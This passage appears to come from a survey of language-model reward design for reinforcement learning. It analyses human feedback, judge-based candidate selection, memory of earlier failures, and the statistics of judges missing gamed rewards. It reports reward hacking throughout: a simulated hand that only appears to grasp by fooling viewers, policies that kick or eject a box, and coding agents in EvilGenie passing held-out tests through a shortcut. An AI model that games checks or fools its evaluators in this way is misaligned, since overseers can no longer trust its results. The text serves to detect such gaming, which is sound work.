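If viewers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But all 20 watched the same two policies, so the test provides little evidence about whether another series of comments would produce an equally good gait. Each round trained only one program, and luck in training could have affected the result.

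The preferred humanoid ran 26% more slowly, so it did worse on the written instruction, which asked only for speed. People's comments had introduced a different goal, a gait that looks like running, and Eureka's task score could not have guided the search toward it.

The automatic search optimized for speed while the person asked for a better gait, so the test did not compare the two kinds of feedback on equal terms. An automatic search that scored posture or step rhythm might have produced a gait that viewers liked as much, although somebody would first have had to define that score.

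Ma and colleagues describe the new gait as safer and more stable. The viewers' preferences are only weak evidence for this, because a video doesn't show how hard the feet hit the ground or how much torque the joints need. A count of falls over many episodes would be better evidence of stability.

### Stacking cubes and lying down

In Text2Reward, a user watches a video after each training run and writes a comment, which the language model uses to revise the reward code. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the commenters could see the video and the learning curve but not the code. The authors wrote the comments themselves, so the experiments didn't test the claim that people without programming experience could give this feedback.

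The main test was Stack Cube, in which a robot arm must pick up one cube, put it on another and let go so that it stays still. Xie and colleagues started from six programs that GPT-4 had written, three with a worked example from another task and three without one. Each program received two rounds of comments.

The success rate rose from zero to one with the worked example and improved less without it. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the first program. A comment such as "the arm never lets go of the cube" can fix a program that already separates reaching, grasping and placing. It helps less if the program adds the rewards for these steps together without any order.

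Part of the gain may have come from having two more attempts. The experiment compared the revised programs with the first versions and with an expert's reward, not with programs revised twice without comments.

In the other test, a four-legged simulated robot called Ant had to lie down. It learned to, but the user wanted it the other way up and told the model that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up". The model rewrote the reward, and the new policy did what the user wanted.

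The success rate would not have revealed this problem. In the tests without human feedback, the authors watched 100 rollouts of Ant and counted 98 as successes at lying down. The instruction was ambiguous about which way up Ant should lie, so the robot wasn't gaming the reward, and a user who didn't mind either position would have had nothing to correct.

Xie and colleagues also give the example of a cabinet door, which a robot can open by the handle or by the edge. Pulling the edge may damage the furniture or the robot, so someone watching the video can tell the model to use the handle. A similar comment could have settled a question that the task score left open in Eureka's drawer task.

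### Three comments per racing search

The Gran Turismo study of 2025 compares comments with automatic feedback more directly. With human comments, all ten final agents stayed within the limits on contact and time off the track, compared with three of ten when a language model described the driving instead. A difference this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

One author wrote all the comments. Each search had four rounds but used only three comments, because a comment on the last round's agent could no longer change anything. Ma and colleagues report that without the comments, the performance of the reward functions tended to diverge over the rounds.

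The model included a term for collisions even without comments from people. Ma and colleagues sorted 200 reward programs from the version with comments by the terms they contained. Every program, including those from the first round, before anyone had commented, had some form of reward or penalty for collisions, for leaving the track and for forward progress.

The difficulty was probably in balancing the reward terms. When Ma and colleagues retuned the weights of the generated programs, the programs' rewards correlated almost perfectly with those of the best program, so the programs had differed mainly in how much weight they gave each term. A person who sees an agent push past other cars can tell the model that the collision penalty is still too weak. The automatic description could not do this, because its prompt ruled out any judgement of the driving.

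But weights don't explain everything. Ma and colleagues retrained an agent with retuned weights for two of their weaker searches. In one, the agent finished higher but collided more often, even though its reward was almost perfectly correlated with the best program's.

With human comments, eight of ten final agents stayed within the limits, even with only one agent per round. A lead this large over the version with five agents and no comments would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Three comments seem to have done more to keep agents within the limits than a fivefold increase in training.

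The person commented on agents trained for 300 epochs, while the final agents trained on the chosen reward for 1,500. Longer training could have led to gaming that nobody had seen during the search. The ten final agents show no sign of this in time off the track or contact, but when a search ends with a longer training run, someone needs to check the result again.

### Pointing to the right quantity

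Ma and colleagues hypothesize in the Eureka paper that reward designers generally know which variables are relevant but are less skilled at combining them. They suggest this to explain the results of a separate experiment, in which they used human-written rewards as the first round of the search. On the selected two-handed tasks, the revised rewards scored higher than both the human originals and the rewards that Eureka wrote from scratch, even where the human reward was poor.

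In the humanoid dialogue, for example, the comment "the torso is very low" refers to torso height, which the environment supplies directly, and the model turned the comment into a height limit that worked as intended. "Hopping on one foot" describes a pattern over time. The model had to work out how to recognize hopping from joint positions at a single step, and the penalty it wrote could be zero during a hop.

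In the box task, the comment "it should push the box, not kick it" identifies the violation but leaves the model to define a push. A more helpful comment would be "the hands should stay on the box until it reaches the mark". The model could then reward contact, if the environment provides contact data, and the person could check in the next video whether the hands stay on the box.

A comment can also describe the behaviour accurately without mentioning the part that broke the instruction. If the person sees the kick and writes "the robot is too fast", the model might add a penalty for speed, and the robot might then kick the box more gently.

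### What a viewer can miss

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared short videos of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network learned a reward function from their choices. OpenAI's announcement of the work describes a well-known case in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

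In that system, behaviour that looked right to people earned more reward, so training favoured anything that fooled them. With comments on reward code, training selects less strongly for behaviour that exploits the viewer's mistakes. But if a person approves something that only looks like a grasp, their comment still doesn't show the model that the reward needs to change.

A second camera would have exposed the false grasp. It may not be enough for the ejected box, because the overlap is so brief that most viewers would see a push. They would need the logged contact force to recognize the exploit.

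Rare failures are easy to miss because people watch few rollouts. If a policy kicks the box in 2% of episodes, a person who watches three videos has a 6% chance of seeing a kick. Showing the person the episodes with the highest and lowest returns, which CARD already selects for its language model, would help.

People also find it hard to compare quantities by eye. HackerNoon reprints an account of a reward search in which a volunteer watched videos of six simulated humanoids without knowing their task scores. The volunteer correctly chose the lowest scorer, at 0.192, as the worst. Two others appeared to run faster than the rest, and the volunteer picked the one that scored 4.520 as the best, although the other scored 5.937.

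The account describes this choice as suboptimal. A 31% difference in score was apparently hard to see. The volunteer may also have liked the slower humanoid's gait, as most of the students in the Eureka test did. If so, the choice might reflect something the score didn't measure. An advantage of a comment over a bare choice is that a written reason would help distinguish these explanations.

Someone who sees only the video can't see faults in the code. Even the person in the humanoid dialogue, who did look at the code, noticed the missing penalty but never mentioned that the jump penalty read joint forces. That error stayed in the program from the second round to the last. It is easy to overlook because the variable's name, `feet_off_ground`, describes what the line was supposed to measure. Lifting one robot's feet off the ground in the simulator and checking whether its reward changed would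 have revealed the error.

The commenter's standard may also be personal. People who knew Gran Turismo disagreed about which agent was better in roughly a fifth of comparisons, so a different commenter might have steered the search differently. The prompt presents the comment as ground truth, so if the commenter mistakes an illegal shortcut for clever driving, the model will probably accept the mistake.

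### Watching one agent or all of them

People only have time to comment on a limited number of candidates. The table shows the number of comments that could still affect later code, assuming one search from start to finish.

| Search | Programs trained | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text2Reward on Stack Cube, each series | 3 | 2 |
| Eureka with human comments | up to 5 | 4 |
| Gran Turismo, one agent per round | 4 | 3 |
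| Gran Turismo, five agents per round | 20 | 3 |
| Ordinary Eureka search, if a person commented on every candidate | up to 80 | up to 64 |

Ma and colleagues repeated the ordinary Eureka search five times per task, which would raise the count in the last row to as many as 320 comments for one task. The Gran Turismo paper warns that human effort on this scale largely defeats the purpose of an automated search. Its own system avoids the problem by having a person comment only on the agent the video judge chose.

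How much this saves depends on the length of the training runs. An ordinary Eureka search takes less than a day, so a person would have to comment on as many as 64 policies in that time. Training GT Sophy for about 1,500 epochs takes around ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. At that rate, the 300 epochs of a search round take about two days. Watching the five evaluation recordings in full would take between 50 minutes and two and a half hours per round, which is little work compared with the training time.

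Watching all five agents would also let the person notice when the judge has passed over a better one. In the box task, a judge might choose the kick over the push. If the person saw only the kick, they would object to it, and the model would try to repair the reward code behind it, although another candidate in the same round had already learned to push the box.

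## Choosing among candidates and remembering earlier feedback

Most systems that train several candidates in a round keep only one and give the language model a report on that candidate alone. A Eureka search trains up to 80 candidates over five rounds, but only four of their reports can affect later code, because no revision follows the last round. The selection rule therefore determines which behaviour the model can get feedback on.

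### Three rules for picking a winner

Eureka picks the candidate with the highest task score, RDA the one with the highest average video score, and the Gran Turismo system the one that ranks first in a video judge's pairwise comparisons. Applied to the four policies from the box task, the three rules could give these results:

| Policy | Task score | Average video score | Pairwise wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
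| A: pushes | 1 | 1.00 | 2 or 3 |
| B: kicks | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| C: rocks | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| D: sinks its hand in | 1 | 1.00 | 2 or 3 |

The last column assumes the judge prefers a push to a kick, prefers any delivery to no delivery, and can't tell the push from the ejected box.

If a round produces all four, the task score can select the kick, while the other two rules select the push or the ejected box. If it produces only the kick and the rocking, the task score and the pairwise rule select the kick, but the video average selects the rocking. Given the same candidates, the model would therefore try to fix a different fault depending on which rule chose the winner.

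The Eureka-style baseline in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* has no fixed rule for choosing between candidates. Its agent sees the statistics of both candidates in a round, so it could notice the difference between the kick's 10 steps and the push's 40. In Eureka, the model would have to read 16 reports to do the same.

### The Bradley–Terry ranking

In the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the Gran Turismo agents, an agent of strength bᵢ beats one of strength bⱼ with probability exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ)). If the judge compares every pair n times, the best-fitting strengths make each agent's expected number of wins equal to its actual number, Wᵢ:

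Wᵢ = n Σ exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the other agents. Suppose a judge compares the push, the kick and the rocking 15 times per pair. The push beats the kick 10 to 5 and the rocking 12 to 3, and the kick beats the rocking 10 to 5.

| Agent | Wins | exp(b) | Strength b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | 22 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Kick | 15 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Rocking | 8 | 1 | 0 |

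The fit is exact here. For the push, 15 × (4/6 + 4/5) = 22.

In the Gran Turismo system, Ma and colleagues collect only one verdict per pair. The right-hand side of the equation is larger for a stronger agent, so when all pairs have the same number of comparisons, ranking agents by strength gives the same order as counting their wins. The model would be more useful if some pairs had more comparisons than others.

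With only one verdict per pair, the result also depends heavily on chance. If the agents have the strengths above and the verdicts are independent, the push wins both comparisons 53% of the time, the kick 22% and the rocking 7%. In the remaining 18%, each agent wins once, so all three tie. If the system breaks ties at random, it forwards the push about 59% of the time, even though the judge prefers the push to the kick in two out of three comparisons and to the rocking in four out of five.

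### An honest candidate can lose before anyone diagnoses the other

Suppose one candidate reward function in a round trains a policy that pushes the box and succeeds in only 90% of episodes because pushing carefully sometimes takes too long. Another trains a policy that kicks the box and succeeds in 98%. Eureka selects the second candidate for the next round. The model must then improve the code that produced the kick, and the code that produced the push is no longer in its prompt.

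A later repair may not undo this, because Eureka replaces its stored best reward function only when a new one has a higher task score. Even if a revision in the fourth round restores the push and succeeds in 93% of episodes, Eureka still returns the kick.

*MLREF* uses a stricter version of this rule. It keeps a pool of reward modules, builds each reward from them, and discards any version of the pool whose performance falls more than a set margin below the historical best. If no version survives, it rolls back to the previous pool and shows the model the failed attempts. This protects the search from a bad round. But with a margin of 0.03, the repaired push at 0.93 would count as a failure next to the kick's 0.98, and the model would be told to try something else.

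A new policy can also inherit behaviour from the previous winner. Lee and colleagues report that RDA may start training new policies from the previous winner's saved policy. The Gran Turismo system reuses the winner's replay buffer, the stored experience that the algorithm learns from. Both methods save training time, but a new policy may then kick because the policy it started from already did, and the model could wrongly attribute the kicking to the new reward code. Ma and colleagues train the final racing agent from scratch without the old buffer. This removes the inherited influence from the final result, but not from the choices that led to it.

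### The arithmetic of repeated selection

A judge that rarely makes mistakes can still make one somewhere in a long search. Suppose every candidate games the reward and the judge passes each one with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n candidates passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one passes |
| --- | --- |
| 8 (one RDA round on a humanoid task) | 34% |
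| 20 (an RDA search on a robot-arm task) | 64% |
| 40 (an RDA search on a humanoid task) | 87% |
| 80 (the size of an Eureka search) | 98% |

If the judge accepts even one gaming candidate, that is enough for RDA to return a gaming reward, because the accepted candidate outranks all the rejected ones and RDA returns the best reward from any round. To keep the chance of this at 5% over 40 candidates, the judge could accept only about 0.13% of gaming candidates.

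This matters even if some candidates don't game the reward. If nine in ten do, and the judge passes 5% of those and 90% of the rest, a third of the candidates it passes are gaming the reward.

RDA judges three rollouts per policy. If a gaming policy had to fool the judge in all three, and the errors were independent, the figure for 40 candidates would drop from 87% to 0.5%. But three rollouts of one policy, filmed from the same angle, look much alike, and if the judge always made the same mistake on all three, the figure would stay at 87%.

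Errors on different candidates aren't independent either. All the candidates share a judge, a camera and an instruction, and after the first round they derive from the same code. Some may even be the same reward under different names. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) examined Eureka's candidates for a four-legged robot called Ant and found that candidates 9 and 15, from the same round, had the same logic, though the speed term was named `forward_velocity_reward` in one and `velocity_reward` in the other. The Gran Turismo programs were also nearly identical apart from their weights.

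Shared errors lower the chance that at least one candidate passes. If the 40 candidates form eight groups of five, and the judge always gives the same verdict within a group, the chance is 34%. If the judge always gives all 40 the same verdict, the chance is 5%, but when it errs, it passes every candidate, and there are no rejections to suggest that anything is wrong.

Revision pushes the 87% figure up. After each round the model rewrites the code to address the judge's criticisms, so later candidates may be better at satisfying the judge whether or not they do the task properly. If the pass rate for gaming candidates rose from 5% in the first round to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% in the next four, the chance of at least one passing over 40 independent verdicts would be 99.9%. The 87% therefore illustrates how errors add up, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

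Selection by task score has a similar problem with luck. Ma and colleagues train each intermediate candidate only once. Suppose 16 rewards are equally good and their scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 16 will score about 0.09 above the average, and the model will revise the code as if the code had caused the difference. Ma and colleagues evaluate the final reward with five new training runs, which corrects the published score, but by then the lucky results have already influenced the code.

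### Short and long memories

Eureka's prompt contains only the original instructions, the last winning code and the report on that code. Ma and colleagues call this "Markovian", meaning that the next step depends only on the current state. They chose this design because a language model can read only a limited amount of text, and they report that it works well in practice.

If the prompt omits earlier feedback, the model can bring back an exploit it had already removed. Suppose all the first-round candidates for the box task fail, and the robot trained on the one chosen for revision rocks the box back and forth. The model removes the `max` from the progress term, so that backward movement reduces the reward. In the next report, progress is slightly negative early in training, when the robot mostly knocks the box the wrong way. The prompt doesn't mention the earlier rocking, and the model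 clips progress at zero to avoid confusing negative values. This restores the `max`, so rocking earns reward again.

A comment beside the progress term explaining why it must be able to go negative would help. Eureka keeps the winning program, so the comment would last as long as the line it explains. Eureka's prompts include no instruction to write such comments.

CARD keeps the whole dialogue, including the feedback from every round. Sun and colleagues argue that this lets the model notice when a revision has made things worse. CARD tries one program at a time and makes only two revisions, so its record is short. A longer record doesn't guarantee better revisions. In Eureka's humanoid dialogue, the model dropped the low-torso penalty even though it probably still had the earlier conversation.

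A full record of earlier candidates takes up more of the prompt as the search gets longer. Suppose the code and report for one candidate take up 2,000 tokens, the units in which a model reads text. Over four revisions, prompts that keep only the last winner would include 8,000 tokens of history in total, while prompts that keep every winner would include 20,000. If the prompts also kept the losers, the last one alone would include 128,000 tokens for Eureka's 64 earlier candidates. The model could have trouble finding the important failure among so many reports.

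### Records that keep failures

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 keep a shorter record. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) describes earlier rewards by the state variables they used and the operations applied to those variables. It argues that putting the last round's code directly into the prompt makes the model explore less. For the box, such a record could show that no reward has yet used the hands' positions, but not that an earlier reward led to rocking, unless somebody added that.

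*LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step E-Commerce Payment Fraud Risk Detection* (2025) records failures more directly, though in payments rather than robotics. If every reward in a round fails in training or evaluation, the prompt lists them all with information about what went wrong. The model then writes guidance for itself in fewer than 1,000 tokens. For the rocking box, this could be a rule that moving the box back must lose as much reward as moving it forward earns. The guidance takes few tokens, but it would include any wrong diagnosis the model made.

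People can write the rules instead. The grid-world system in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* ends its revision prompt with a fixed list of three common failures, including an instruction not to add bonuses at every step. The list carries lessons from one task to another without growing, but it covers only failures that people had already seen when they wrote it. In one example, success in short test runs rose from 29% to 99% over the revisions. The prompt also contained the previous code, the results and a diagnosis, so the improvement can't be attributed to the list alone.

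*MLREF* stores working parts of earlier rewards as well as failed attempts. Each module has a name, a list of inputs and a description of its purpose, and the description could preserve the reason for an earlier repair. When several versions of the pool pass the performance threshold, *MLREF* merges their modules. A term for hand contact could therefore survive even if the candidate that introduced it scored below one whose policy learned to kick.

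It also sets each module's weight partly by how closely its reward follows the task score during training. This would help against the rocking, where progress rises but success stays at zero. The kick raises progress and success together, so the module would get more weight.

RF-Agent keeps every reward in a tree, along with its score, its feedback and the reasoning behind it. A new reward can draw on its parent, on the chain of ancestors, on high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, or on randomly chosen ones that it must differ from. The ancestors could show the model why an earlier revision made a change. To decide which reward to develop next, *RF-Agent* calculates

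(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ(√(2 log(N_parent + 1)/N) + v).

Q reflects the task scores of a reward and its descendants. N is the number of visits to that reward, and v comes from the model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so the search favors rarely visited rewards more strongly early.

Suppose the parent has five visits, a kick has a scaled Q of 1 after four visits, and a push has 0.8 after one. Both have the same v, which the scores below omit. With λ = 0.5, the kick gets 1.47 and the push 1.75, so the search returns to the push. With λ = 0.1, the kick gets 1.09 and the push 0.99, so the search chooses the kick. The search can therefore revisit a candidate that rewards the intended behavior, which Eureka would not do, but the final choice still depends on the task score.

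Both RF-Agent and MLREF report better results than Eureka on 17 tasks. MLREF outperformed the earlier methods by 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation, and its performance varied less from round to round. Ablation tests support each of MLREF's main parts and RF-Agent's overall design. However, the higher task scores could come from either intended behaviour or more effective gaming. A more direct test would repair a known exploit and count how often later revisions bring it back under each kind of memory.

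### Saving a measure for the end

In RDA, GPT-5 both selects the winning candidate and explains its faults. If GPT-5 misses that the hand is inside the box, the candidate that ejects the box can win, and the report will describe a good push. A different model rates the final policies, but Lee and colleagues use those ratings to compare methods, not to reject reward functions.

In the main version of the Gran Turismo system, a video judge chooses the agent and a person comments on it. Ma and colleagues check contact with other cars and time off the track only after the search. Most of the final agents from the version without human comments failed this check.

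The evaluation may still miss rare offences. Ma and colleagues ran 100 races per agent but kept only the middle half by performance, to reduce the effect of chance. If an agent rammed other cars in one race in ten and finished unusually high or low in those races, the evaluation could exclude all of them.

RHYVE, the method that compares rewards partway through training, holds back training seeds instead of a separate measure. Wu and colleagues chose a warm-up schedule on some seeds and tested it on others. With the chosen schedules, peak success averaged 0.30 and 0.80 on two sets of rewards written by language models, compared with 0.21 and 0.64 for a fixed warm-up. The chosen schedules were tested on only five seeds and the fixed one on eight, so the difference may be due to chance. Testing on new seeds can show that a choice was lucky, but a kick that passes the task score on one seed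 will probably pass it on another.

*EvilGenie* (2025) provides a similar example with coding agents. It gave them programming problems with some tests visible and others held back. On problems with a clear specification, only three gaming solutions passed both sets of tests. All three came from Claude Code with Sonnet 4, which used a shortcut that worked because the test cases were poorly distributed, leaving the same gap in both sets.

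For the box, a useful final check would measure something the success rate leaves out. The share of the box's moving steps on which a hand touches it would expose the kick, and the largest contact force would expose the ejection. The designer also has to keep the check out of the search, because repeating the whole search until a policy passes turns the check into another selection rule. If each gaming policy has a 5% chance of passing, ten independent searches that all end in gaming would produce at least one pass about 40% of the time.
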